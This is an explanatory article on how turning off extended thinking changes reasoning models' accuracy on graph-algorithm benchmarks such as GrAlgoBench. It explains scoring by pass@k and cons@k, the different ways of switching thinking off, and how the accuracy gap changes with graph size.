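# How switching off extended thinking affects reasoning models on hard graph problems

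## Graph problems, reasoning models and chain-of-thought

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it answers. Developers call this working "thinking", and users can turn it off in many models to save time and money. Graph problems, which ask about networks of points and links, are a hard test of thinking because finding the answer usually takes several steps. Researchers have used them to measure how much accuracy a model loses without thinking, and whether the loss grows with the size of the network.

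### Graphs as text

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. On a map of flights, the nodes are airports and the edges are direct routes. An edge can have a weight, such as a distance. In a directed graph, each edge runs only one way. A path is a sequence of edges from one node to another. In an undirected graph, a connected component is a group of nodes with paths to one another but not to any node outside the group.

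A language model takes text as input, so it usually receives a graph as a list of edges. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models Through Graph Algorithm Problems*, built a benchmark, GrAlgoBench, from such lists. One of their prompts describes a graph of 12 nodes, labelled 0 to 11, and lists 13 edges as triples of numbers, such as "0, 5, 3" for an edge of weight 3 between nodes 0 and 5. Other prompts use real names, such as pairs of Wikipedia articles with a hyperlink between them. A person would probably draw the graph, but the model has only the list, in which two edges of the same path can be far apart.

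### A search on eight nodes

Suppose a graph has nodes 0 to 7 and seven edges: 0–3, 0–6, 1–4, 2–5, 2–6, 3–6 and 5–7. Is there a path from node 0 to node 7?

Breadth-first search solves this by moving outward from the start one edge at a time. It keeps a visited set of every node found so far and a frontier of the nodes found in the latest step. At each step, it looks up the neighbours of the frontier nodes and keeps those not already in the visited set.

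| Step | Nodes looked up | New nodes | Frontier | Visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3, 6 | 3, 6 | 0, 3, 6 |
| 2 | 3, 6 | 2 | 2 | 0, 2, 3, 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 |
| 5 | 7 | none | empty | 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 |

The search reaches node 7 at step 4, so the answer is yes, by the path 0–6–2–5–7. If the question had been about node 4, the search would have continued to step 5, where the frontier is empty and node 4 is still unvisited, so the answer would have been no. The search can stop as soon as it finds the target, but it must cover the whole component before it can answer no.

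Now suppose the model must reply with "yes" or "no" as its first word. Nodes 7 and 4 each occur in a single edge, 5–7 and 1–4, and neither 5 nor 1 is a neighbour of node 0. The two targets look the same at a glance, but only one is reachable. To get both right, except by luck, the model has to follow the chain internally, without writing down the visited set. The written search replaces that with a series of small lookups, each starting from a set already on the page. It can still fail if node 2 is overlooked at step 2, which leads to a false "no".

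### Tokens and computation

The two ways of answering differ because of how a language model produces text, which is one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. For each new token, the network runs once through its layers and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the network runs again.

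A model uses the same number of layers for an easy question as for a hard one. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, has 64, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The largest model in that family has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them on each token. A one-word answer therefore comes from one final pass through the same layers, whether the question is about eight nodes or eight hundred. A longer edge list does require more computation, because the model has more text to read and more earlier text to look back over. But this adds no layers, and there are formal limits on what a fixed number of layers can work out in one pass.

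A model that writes 5,000 tokens before its answer runs 5,000 more times, and each run can build on the tokens from earlier runs. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

### From worked examples to a switch

At first, models did not write such passages unprompted. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked examples before the question, and large models then wrote out their own intermediate steps, which the paper calls a chain of thought. One question describes a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after seeing examples that gave only answers, but after seeing worked examples it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

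The gains depended on the problem. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school word problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models. On problems with a single operation, it barely rose or even fell. Models well below about 100 billion parameters did not benefit, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

Wei and colleagues also tested why the steps helped. When the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, accuracy stayed about the same as without any reasoning. That fits the account above, since a token can draw only on text that comes before it. Their other test fits that account less well. Having the model write a row of dots before the answer, which gave it extra tokens with no content, did not help either. Extra runs through the network were evidently not enough; the tokens had to carry intermediate results. I would want a stronger version of this test,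 though, because the rows were only as long as the equation for each problem and nobody had trained the models to use dots.

Developers then trained models to reason this way instead of prompting them with examples. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever led to reward. On AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. o1's accuracy rose with the time it spent thinking.

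OpenAI kept the details to itself, but DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) set out a recipe in full. For each question, the model in training, R1-Zero, wrote 16 responses. A program gave reward for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning between the right tags, and it did not judge the reasoning itself. Training then compared each response with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

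If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right response then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training shifts probability from wrong responses to right ones. Single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew much longer, with more checking and more changes of approach, although the reward did not depend on length.

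Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) announced that users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet could turn thinking on or off in "the very same model". Qwen3 offered the same choice within months, after training on responses both with and without reasoning. In thinking mode, such a model writes a reasoning passage before its answer; in non-thinking mode, that passage is disabled or empty. The answer itself can contain worked steps in either mode. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *AdaptThink* that the passage usually holds the exploration and self-checking, while the final solution holds only the correct steps and the result.

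By late 2026, users could no longer switch off thinking in some of the strongest closed models. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 among the models that always have thinking available, while Sonnet 5 and Haiku 5.5 still accept an off setting. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept a reasoning effort of "none". Open models are better for studying the effect of switching thinking off. Of the 21 that *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested on images, video and other inputs, 13 have an official thinking mode.

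### Scoring several attempts

Sampling makes a model's answers vary, so researchers often ask it the same question several times. In the earlier eight-node graph, three other nodes (2, 3 and 6) lie within two edges of node 0. If five attempts to count them give 3, 4, 3, 2 and 5, only two are right, but 3 is still the most common answer. On a question about another graph, where the right answer is 6, five attempts might give 4, 4, 6, 4 and 7. The most common answer is then 4, which is wrong, although one attempt is right.

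Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Cons@k ("cons" is short for consensus) is the share for which the most common of the k answers is correct. Across these two problems, pass@5 is 100%, cons@5 is 50%, and 30% of the individual answers are correct.

Pass@k and cons@k can differ widely. On graphs of 16 to 30 nodes, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B, an older model without a thinking mode, reached 49% on pass@8 and 15% on cons@8. Cons@k is closer to what a user would get, because someone who does not know the answer can choose the most common one but cannot identify which attempt is correct. Pass@k is also nearly useless on yes-or-no questions, where five random guesses include the right answer 97% of the time.

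Voting often beats a single attempt. With 64 samples it raised o1's score on AIME from 74% to 83%, and it raised R1-Zero's from 77.9% to 86.7%. Stanford course slides (2026) report that voting had earlier raised the model Minerva's score on a mathematics benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, and that the benefit levels off before 100 samples.

### Polynomial time and NP-hardness

Computer scientists have a separate measure of difficulty, which applies to algorithms rather than language models. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Breadth-first search, for example, handles each node and each edge a small, fixed number of times, so on a graph of 140 nodes and 410 edges it needs about 550 basic steps, up to a constant factor.

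A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair shares an edge. In the eight-node graph, the largest clique consists of nodes 0, 3 and 6. Finding the largest clique is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. No known algorithm solves all cases of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. According to Zhang and colleagues, the running time of the best exact methods for cliques grows roughly as 1.1996 to the power of the number of nodes, which is about 38 for 20 nodes and more than 100 billion for 140.

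These are worst cases, and a particular graph can be much easier. The label also doesn't predict which problems will be hard for a language model. On graphs of 31 to 50 nodes, Qwen3-32B with thinking on scored 76% on cons@8 for finding the largest clique. It scored only 30% for finding the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of edges that links all the nodes, even though that problem has a fast and simple algorithm.

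### Why researchers use graphs for this

Mathematics exams are becoming less useful as tests. GPT-5 scored 94.3% on AIME 2025, and people have to write each harder problem by hand. Researchers can make graph problems harder by adding nodes. GrAlgoBench uses graphs of 8 to 160 nodes in six size bands, with 50 problems per band for each of nine tasks. The answers are numbers or node names, so a program can check them by exact match, without needing a rule for whether 1/3 and 0.333 count as the same answer. Researchers can also make new problems easily by changing a few edges, and a model is unlikely to have seen those exact graphs in training.

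In GrAlgoBench, however, other properties change along with graph size. Between the smallest and largest bands, the average graph grows from about 12 nodes to 139, its density (the share of possible edges that are present) drops from 0.31 to 0.04, and the prompts get longer. A fall in accuracy from one band to the next therefore cannot be attributed to size alone.

The way the graph is written may also matter. Zhang and colleagues compared edge lists with three other formats and concluded that the choice hardly affects performance. Their figures for Qwen3-32B support this on graphs of up to 30 nodes, but less so at 31 to 50 nodes, where the model's pass@8 on minimum spanning trees was 23% with a list of named edges and 53% when numbers replaced the names.

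## What is removed when thinking is switched off

A comparison can also mislead because researchers turn thinking off in several ways, and these methods don't all remove the same thing.

Kim, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HYPERTHINK*, express thinking mode in two steps:

c ~ p(c | q), then r ~ p(r | q, c)

Here q is the question, c is the reasoning passage and r is the response. The sign "~" means that the model samples the text on the left from the probabilities on the right. Non-thinking mode has only one step:

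r ~ p(r | q)

Switching thinking off removes the thinking passage, but the response can still be long. A model with thinking off might answer only "yes" when asked whether a path exists in the earlier eight-node graph, or it might write out the whole search before answering.

### Versions of "off"

| Version | Weights | Reasoning passage | Worked steps in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's off switch | same | disabled or empty | possible |
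| Provider's lowest effort setting | same | sometimes short rather than absent | possible |
| Empty or faked passage | same | empty, or one stock sentence | possible |
| Sibling model | different | none | possible |
| Demand for the bare answer | same | usually off as well | forbidden, but they may appear anyway |

The easiest way to switch off thinking is to use the provider's control. Qwen3 has an on/off switch, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a scale of reasoning effort that starts at "none". Anyone can check what the switch does in an open model. Qwen3's switch inserts an empty thinking passage, and the model continues from there. Users of a closed model have to rely on the provider's description and the number of reasoning tokens billed.

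Some models have no switch for turning thinking off. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) worked with one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They filled in its reasoning passage with only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking.", and the model went straight on to its solution. They called this method NoThinking. *AdaptThink* simplified it by leaving the passage empty, and trained models to choose between thinking and NoThinking for each problem.

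Like a built-in switch, a faked thinking passage does not change the model's weights. But Qwen3 was trained on empty passages, while the distilled model was trained on responses that contained real reasoning, so some of any loss in accuracy could come from the unfamiliar input. NoThinking still matched thinking on two sets of formal theorem-proving problems, with less than a third of the tokens. On five sets of mathematics and coding problems, it was less accurate on single attempts but caught up on pass@k as the number of attempts grew.

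A sibling comparison changes the weights too, so the difference in accuracy has two parts:

thinking model − sibling = (thinking on − thinking off) + (thinking off − sibling)

The first bracket is the effect of the passage, and the second is the effect of different training. Ma and colleagues had the data to separate them because they also tested Qwen-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with the same architecture. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the reasoning model scored far above the Instruct model even with the faked passage, so its training had evidently improved more than the thinking it writes in that passage. Someone who compared only the reasoning model with thinking on and the Instruct model would have credited the whole difference to thinking.

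Demanding a bare answer is the only way of switching off thinking that also aims to remove worked steps from the answer. A user can ask for a bare answer in the prompt, or begin the model's reply with "The answer is" and let the model finish it. With either method, the model may still reason in words.

### Reasoning that moves into the answer

*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reasoning remains in a response after thinking is switched off. It tested six models on two sets each of yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and open-ended problems. The open-ended sets were GSM8K (the school word problems mentioned earlier) and MATH (harder competition problems). None of the six sets consists of graph problems, but most tasks in GrAlgoBench are also open-ended, since the model has to produce a number without options to choose from.

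Lei and colleagues split each response into the final answer and the text before it, and used three measures:

- The empty-thinking rate is the share of responses that contain only the answer.
- Question–pre-answer relevance scores how closely the earlier text relates to the question. A separate model turns both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, or 0 if there is no earlier text.
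- The explicit inference rate is the share of responses with at least one visible step of reasoning, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option.

One response from Qwen3-235B opened with "The correct answer is:" and then gave a letter. It was not strictly a bare answer, but it scored only 0.31 for relevance and contained no inference. GPT-5.5 judged whether each response contained inference, without knowing which model wrote it or whether the answer was right. Five people labelled a sample of 600 responses, and their labels agreed with GPT-5.5's 98.8% of the time on average.

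With thinking off or at its lowest setting, explicit inference appeared in 5% of responses to yes-or-no questions, 46% of responses to multiple-choice questions and 99.7% of responses to open-ended ones. The models differed mainly on the first two types. Explicit inference appeared in none of Qwen3-32B's yes-or-no responses and 37% of its multiple-choice responses, compared with 12% and 69% for the larger Qwen3-235B. On open-ended questions, all three Qwen3 models were above 99%.

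With thinking still off, the researchers then instructed the models to give the final answer without any reasoning. The table shows how often each model complied on the open-ended problems and how its accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K: bare answers | GSM8K: change in accuracy | MATH: bare answers | MATH: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | +0.1 | 2% | +0.5 |
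| Qwen3-32B | 93% | −49.0 | 27% | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1% | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87% | −25.1 | 61% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | +11.0 | 0% | +12.6 |

Much of the models' accuracy depended on the steps they wrote out in their answers. Models that complied with the instruction to leave out these steps lost accuracy, while Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B kept writing them and lost almost nothing. Qwen3-32B usually complied on GSM8K, where its accuracy fell from 93% to 44%, but usually did not on MATH, where it fell only from 72% to 66%. A milder instruction, which allowed a very short lead-in but no explanation, cut its MATH score to 37%.

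Gemini's rise is harder to explain, and Lei and colleagues do not give a cause. The model failed to use the required answer format far more often than the other models, so better formatting under the strict instruction may account for some of the rise.

In another test, the start of the reply was written for the model, so that the next thing it wrote had to be the answer. Across the three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mean accuracy on open-ended problems fell from 84% to 33%. Part of the drop came from DeepSeek, which gave no usable first answer in more than a fifth of its responses. The Qwen3 models almost always gave one but still scored only 19% to 41%. This setup did not prevent all reasoning. In one response, Qwen3-235B wrote the whole calculation inside the space for the answer.

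How often a model reasons explicitly with thinking off also depends on the form of the question. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers in two ways: a yes-or-no version that asked whether a proposed answer was correct, and an open-ended version without the options. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B showed explicit inference in 87% of its responses to the original questions, 37% of those to the yes-or-no versions and 90% of those to the open-ended versions. The same may be true of graph tasks. With thinking off, a model may simply guess when asked whether two nodes are connected, but write out a search when asked to count the nodes within three edges. The gap between thinking on and off could then differ between the two tasks partly because switching thinking off removed more reasoning from one than from the other.

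### Lowest settings that are not off

Gemini 3 Flash, the last model in the table, had no true off setting. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested the same model in a comparison of five model families and called its "minimal" setting "not a clean 'thinking-off' control". The model still reasons very slightly at that setting, so Madur described the Gemini test as minimal thinking against low thinking. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro could not be included because it did not support even the minimal setting.

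Lei and colleagues likewise class the minimal setting as "near-off" and leave Gemini out of their average for bare answers. Their strictest measure also uses the provider's signals that hidden reasoning took place. By that measure, Gemini never gave a bare answer, even to a yes-or-no question under the strict instruction.

Researchers can no longer switch off thinking in some of the strongest closed models, so with those models they can only compare less thinking with more. If thinking helps, that comparison will probably understate how much.

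Models also differ in how much they think when thinking is switched on. Madur chose light thinking settings for all five models and counted the reasoning tokens they used on short moral dilemmas. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 33, GPT-5.5 used 84, Gemini 3 Flash used 532, DeepSeek-V3.1 used 912 and Qwen3.5-397B used 2,639. Thinking changed Claude's verdict on 1% of the dilemmas and Qwen3.5's on 9%. Claude's lower figure might mean that thinking has little effect on its judgments, or only that it did very little thinking.

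Madur's prompt handled visible reasoning well by listing the verdict before the reasons, which few graph studies do. A model that followed this order had no visible steps to draw on when it gave its verdict, so the two modes differed mainly in the hidden reasoning.

### Token limits and sampling settings

A reasoning passage can use thousands of tokens, and most tests limit the length of the whole response. If the model reaches the limit while still thinking, it gives no answer, and the grading program marks the problem wrong. This probably happened in some of the *Thinking Inertia* results. Lei and colleagues ran the two smaller Qwen3 models on their own machines, with a limit of 4,096 tokens when thinking was on and 1,024 when it was off. They ran Qwen3-235B through a provider, with a limit of 8,192 tokens in both modes.

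| Model | Token limit, on / off | StrategyQA, on / off | MMLU-Pro, on / off | MATH, on / off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4,096 / 1,024 | 72.2% / 64.9% | 53.4% / 56.7% | 55.3% / 69.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 / 1,024 | 81.5% / 71.3% | 65.9% / 69.1% | 59.1% / 72.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8,192 / 8,192 | 83.3% / 75.4% | 82.0% / 77.9% | 73.3% / 75.9% |

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, thinking helped all three models. On MATH, the two smaller ones seem to have scored about 13 points lower with it. It would be odd if thinking hurt most on competition mathematics, where the developers of reasoning models report some of their largest gains. The paper does not explain the drop, but the most likely cause is that many passages hit the limit. With twice the limit, Qwen3-235B lost less than 3 points on MATH and gained 4 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. This supports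 the explanation but does not prove it, because Qwen3-235B is also a much larger model.

For graph problems, a fixed limit could distort how the gap changes with graph size, as well as how large the gap is. Larger graphs probably need longer passages, so the limit would cut off more of them as graphs grow. The gap would then shrink on larger graphs even if thinking remained just as useful to a model with room to finish.

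Comparisons at equal token limits can also be unfair. Ma and colleagues gave thinking and NoThinking the same token budget and made the model state its final answer as soon as the tokens ran out. On AMC 2023, another school mathematics competition, NoThinking scored 51.3% with 700 tokens and thinking scored 28.9%. That result is useful to someone limited to 700 tokens. But it compares short, mostly complete solutions with long ones that the researchers cut off partway, so it is little evidence of how well thinking performs when it finishes. With about 3,500 tokens, thinking scored higher on single attempts.

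Sampling settings can have a similar effect. Temperature controls how random each token choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token. Madur set it to zero for three of the models and used the providers' defaults for Claude and GPT-5.5, because Anthropic's interface did not allow zero with extended thinking. If Claude's non-thinking runs were set to zero, its thinking runs would need another value, and some of the difference between them could then come from temperature. Temperature also affects pass@k and cons@k, since both depend on how much the attempts vary.

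### The Qwen3-235B siblings

In GrAlgoBench, switching off thinking lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 63% to 23% on graphs of 31 to 50 nodes, with the same weights. Zhang and colleagues found smaller gaps between two separately trained versions of Qwen3-235B, called Thinking and Instruct, which seems to suggest that thinking matters less on graphs. On cons@8, the Thinking model scored 97% and the Instruct model 86% on graphs of 31 to 50 nodes, and they scored 58% and 48% on graphs of 81 to 120 nodes.

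A ceiling effect only partly explains the small gap between the two models. The Thinking model scored close to the maximum at 31 to 50 nodes, but it had plenty of room to score higher at 81 to 120 nodes, and the gap was still only 10 points. On search tasks with 121 to 160 nodes, both models scored 28%. Zhang and colleagues used the same settings throughout, with a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

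One possible explanation is that the Instruct model reasons at length in its visible response, which would serve the same purpose as extended thinking. Comparing the lengths of the two models' responses would test this directly, but Zhang and colleagues do not report the lengths or describe how the Instruct model was trained.

Indirect evidence makes this explanation plausible. Nearly every open-ended response in *Thinking Inertia* contained visible reasoning, and the switchable Qwen3-235B kept reasoning in 99% of them even under the strict instruction. Visible reasoning can also be long. On LiveCodeBench, Ma and colleagues found that a faked thinking passage barely reduced the number of tokens, which suggests that the model did much of the same reasoning in its answer. Thinking still scored higher there on single attempts, so visible reasoning did not fully replace it.

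However, Qwen3-32B also writes visible steps when thinking is off. It did so in 99.6% of its open-ended responses in *Thinking Inertia*. In GrAlgoBench, its non-thinking responses contained mistakes in how it updated intermediate results, which a reader can find only if the model has written those results down. The presence of worked steps alone therefore cannot explain why one model did well and the other collapsed. The length and quality of the steps might, but the explicit inference rate measures neither, since it counts a response with one equation the same as one with five pages of search.

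The two models also differ in size, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. With thinking off, the switchable Qwen3-235B beat Qwen3-32B by 1 to 9 points on the six sets of questions in *Thinking Inertia*. On graphs of 31 to 50 nodes, the Instruct model beat Qwen3-32B with thinking off by 63 points. This suggests that training also contributes to the gap, though the comparison is rough because the graph tasks are different and left more room for improvement. Testing the switchable Qwen3-235B on the same graphs with thinking off would help separate the effects of size and training.

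Thinking could matter a lot even though the siblings differ by only 11 points, because the formula for sibling comparisons also includes the effect of their different training. Suppose that emptying the Thinking model's passage would lower its score by 40 points, as it did for Qwen3-32B, and that the Instruct model's training made it 29 points better than the Thinking model with an empty passage. The siblings would then differ by 11 points. Zhang and colleagues did not test the Thinking model with an empty passage, so we cannot tell from their results how many points the passage adds.

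Scores differ more between other sibling models. On graphs of 81 to 120 nodes, DeepSeek-R1 scored 55% and DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, scored 30%. R1's score needs some caution because its pass@k and cons@k are identical on two of the three groups of tasks, which is surprising for a model that was supposed to answer each question four times.

### What a clean comparison needs

To isolate the effect of the reasoning passage, a researcher needs one model with fixed weights, the same question and instructions in both modes, and a setting that turns the passage off completely. Temperature, the number of attempts and the scoring rule should also match. The token limit should be high enough for nearly all responses to finish in either mode, and the researcher should report how many did not. The researcher should also report the lengths of the passage and the answer separately, because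 otherwise readers cannot tell how much reasoning moved from the passage into the answer.

That design still leaves the model free to reason in its answer. To measure the total effect of written reasoning, the researcher needs a third condition, with thinking off and the model told to give only its answer. The researcher also has to check that the model complied. Results under the second and third conditions may be almost the same on yes-or-no questions, but they can differ by 50 points on open-ended ones.

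GrAlgoBench's comparison of Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off meets most of the requirements for isolating the effect of the thinking passage. Both modes use the same weights, temperature, token limit and number of attempts, but GrAlgoBench does not report response lengths or how often the model ran out of tokens. The 40-point gap at 31 to 50 nodes is best read as the effect of removing the thinking passage while still allowing visible reasoning. The gap would probably be larger if visible reasoning were removed too.

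## How the gap changes with the number of nodes

GrAlgoBench tested Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off at six graph sizes. In percentage points, the 40-point gap at 31 to 50 nodes is close to the largest of the six, and the gap is much smaller on the biggest graphs. Other ways of measuring the gap give different trends from the same scores.

### Nine tasks on real networks

The benchmark's nine tasks fall into three groups.

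| Group | Task | Answer | Source of the graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Maximum degree | the largest number of edges at any node | streets of Dublin |
| Enumeration | Maximum-weight triangle | the largest total weight of three nodes that all share edges | Wikipedia articles |
| Enumeration | Maximum clique | the size of the largest clique | Wikipedia articles |
| Exploration | Path sum | the number of root-to-leaf paths in a tree whose weights exceed a given total | co-authors in DBLP, a computer science bibliography |
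| Exploration | Distance-k | the number of nodes within k edges of a given node | streets of London |
| Exploration | Diameter | the longest of the shortest paths between pairs of nodes | DBpedia, a database of facts |
| Intuition | Maximum k-core | the size of the largest subgraph in which every node has at least k neighbours | streets of Rome |
| Intuition | Minimum spanning tree | the total weight of the tree | streets of Sydney |
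| Intuition | Distance threshold | the node that can reach the fewest others within a given distance | airports and flight routes |

Each group of tasks suits a different kind of algorithm. Enumeration tasks suit a brute-force check of every candidate, exploration tasks suit search algorithms such as breadth-first search, and intuition tasks suit greedy algorithms, which take the best-looking option at each step. To sort the tasks, Zhang and colleagues posed candidate problems on 300 random graphs and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B, judge which kind of algorithm the reasoning models had used. They kept nine tasks for which the judgment was fairly clear.

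The benchmark's graphs are subgraphs of the real networks, taken either by a random walk or by a breadth-first search that stopped at the required size. There are 2,700 graphs, 450 in each size band. The Qwen3 models answered every problem eight times in each mode, so k is 8 in their pass@k and cons@k scores. The accuracies below are cons@8 scores averaged over the three groups of tasks.

### Qwen3-32B in six size bands

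The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Nodes | Mean nodes | Thinking on | Thinking off | Gap in points | Ratio of accuracies | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 11.6 | 98% | 76% | 22 | 1.3 | 15.5 |
| 16–30 | 22.5 | 85% | 43% | 42 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 31–50 | 39.6 | 63% | 23% | 40 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 51–80 | 61.7 | 43% | 13% | 30 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 81–120 | 97.8 | 27% | 8% | 19 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
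| 121–160 | 139.0 | 20% | 7% | 13 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

Accuracy falls in both modes as graphs grow, and thinking helps in every band. The gap grows between the first two bands but shrinks across the bands from 31 nodes up.

The gap rises from 22 points to 42 and then falls to 13, and chance alone is unlikely to explain either change. If the graphs in a band can be treated as independent samples, the 95% margin of error on each gap is roughly 4 to 7 points, and both changes are much larger than that. The difference between the 42-point and 40-point gaps is within the margin, so the peak could be in either of those two bands.

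The scores are slightly inconsistent at 51–80 nodes, where the table gives averages of 43% with thinking on and 13% with it off, but the separate results for the nine tasks average 39% and 11%. Most of those results are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues scored 30 graphs per task at this size instead of 50. The gap is 28 points by the separate results and 30 by the table, so the pattern still holds.

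### Percentage points, ceilings and floors

The gap in percentage points is how many more graphs the model will get right with thinking on, out of 100 graphs like these. It is 42 at 16–30 nodes and 13 at 121–160 nodes.

Accuracy cannot go above 100% or below 0%, which limits the gap on the smallest and largest graphs and leaves room for a large gap only on those in between. On the smallest graphs, Qwen3-32B scored 76% without thinking, so thinking could add at most 24 points, and it added 22. On the largest graphs, the model scored only 20% with thinking, so the gap could be at most 20 points.

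To see how strong this effect is, suppose that thinking always multiplies the odds of a right answer by 6, whatever the size of the graph. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 50% means odds of 1 and 90% means odds of 9.

| Thinking off | Thinking on | Gap in points | Ratio of accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 8 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 86% | 36 | 1.7 |
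| 10% | 40% | 30 | 4.0 |
| 2% | 11% | 9 | 5.5 |

The benefit of thinking is constant on the odds scale, but as the number of nodes grows, the accuracy gap in percentage points rises and then falls, while the ratio of accuracies keeps rising. A shrinking gap on large graphs therefore doesn't by itself show that thinking has become less effective there. The problems may simply have become too hard for the model in either mode.

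### Ratios and odds

The ratio of accuracies tells us how many times as many right answers thinking gives. At 81–120 nodes:

27% / 8% ≈ 3.4

This scale suits someone who can easily check answers and wants the most correct ones for their money. If thinking multiplies the cost per problem by less than 3.4, each correct answer costs less with thinking on.

The ratio rises through 81–120 nodes and then dips to 2.9, but the later changes are too small to trust. Without thinking, the model got only about 36 of 450 graphs right at 81–120 nodes and about 32 at 121–160, so a few lucky answers would noticeably change the ratio. Rounding adds more uncertainty, since "8%" could be anything from 7.5% to 8.5%. The safest reading is that the ratio climbs from 1.3 to about 3 by the middle bands and then stays close to that.

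On still larger graphs, the ratio could become almost meaningless. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) tested models on graphs of 10 to 10,000 nodes. When Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, had to reason in text, it scored 31.7% on the smallest graphs and 0.5% on the largest, whose descriptions are about 117,000 tokens long. At 0.5%, a model would double its score by getting one more answer right in every 200.

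The ratio also depends on whether we count right answers or wrong ones. On the smallest graphs, thinking multiplied right answers by 1.3 and cut wrong answers from 24% to 2%, a factor of 12. On the largest graphs, it nearly tripled right answers but cut wrong answers only from 93% to 80%, a factor of less than 1.2. For a user who needs to rely on every answer, thinking helped far more on the small graphs.

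The odds ratio treats right and wrong answers symmetrically. For 16–30 nodes, the calculation is:

- thinking on: 0.85 / 0.15 ≈ 5.67
- thinking off: 0.43 / 0.57 ≈ 0.75
- odds ratio: 5.67 / 0.75 ≈ 7.5

The odds ratio equals the factor by which right answers rise multiplied by the factor by which wrong answers fall. In GrAlgoBench, the second factor shrinks faster than the first grows, so the odds ratio falls from 15.5 to 3.3.

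The figure of 15.5 is imprecise because it depends on only about nine wrong answers out of 450 with thinking on. Its rough 95% range is 8 to 31, which is still above the range of about 2 to 5 for the largest graphs, so the overall decline is probably real. Averaging over different tasks can distort an odds ratio, but the ratio is also lower for the largest graphs than for the smallest within each of the three groups. It doesn't fall smoothly in any of them.

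The falling odds ratio is better evidence than the gap in points that thinking helps less on large graphs, because the ratio would have stayed constant if thinking multiplied the odds of a correct answer by the same factor at every graph size. It is still not conclusive, because some answers are small whole numbers, such as the size of a clique, that a model can occasionally guess. Lucky guesses would keep the non-thinking score above zero on large graphs and lower the odds ratio.

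### How much larger a graph can the model handle?

All the comparisons so far measure the difference in accuracy on the same graphs. We can also compare how large the graphs can get, with and without extended thinking, before accuracy falls to a given level. The threshold size is the number of nodes at which accuracy falls to 50%.

With thinking on, Qwen3-32B scored 63% at a mean of 39.6 nodes and 43% at a mean of 61.7, so it crossed 50% somewhere between them. If accuracy falls in a straight line between the two points, the crossing is 13/20 of the way along:

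39.6 + (0.63 − 0.50) / (0.63 − 0.43) × (61.7 − 39.6) ≈ 54 nodes

With thinking off, the crossing lies between the two smallest bands:

11.6 + (0.76 − 0.50) / (0.76 − 0.43) × (22.5 − 11.6) ≈ 20 nodes

Thinking therefore raised the threshold size from about 20 nodes to about 54, a factor of 2.7. A second decimal place would be meaningless because each threshold is linearly interpolated between two points on its curve. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale instead gives about 20 and 53 nodes.

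There is nothing special about 50%, and the same calculation works for other accuracies within the range of the data.

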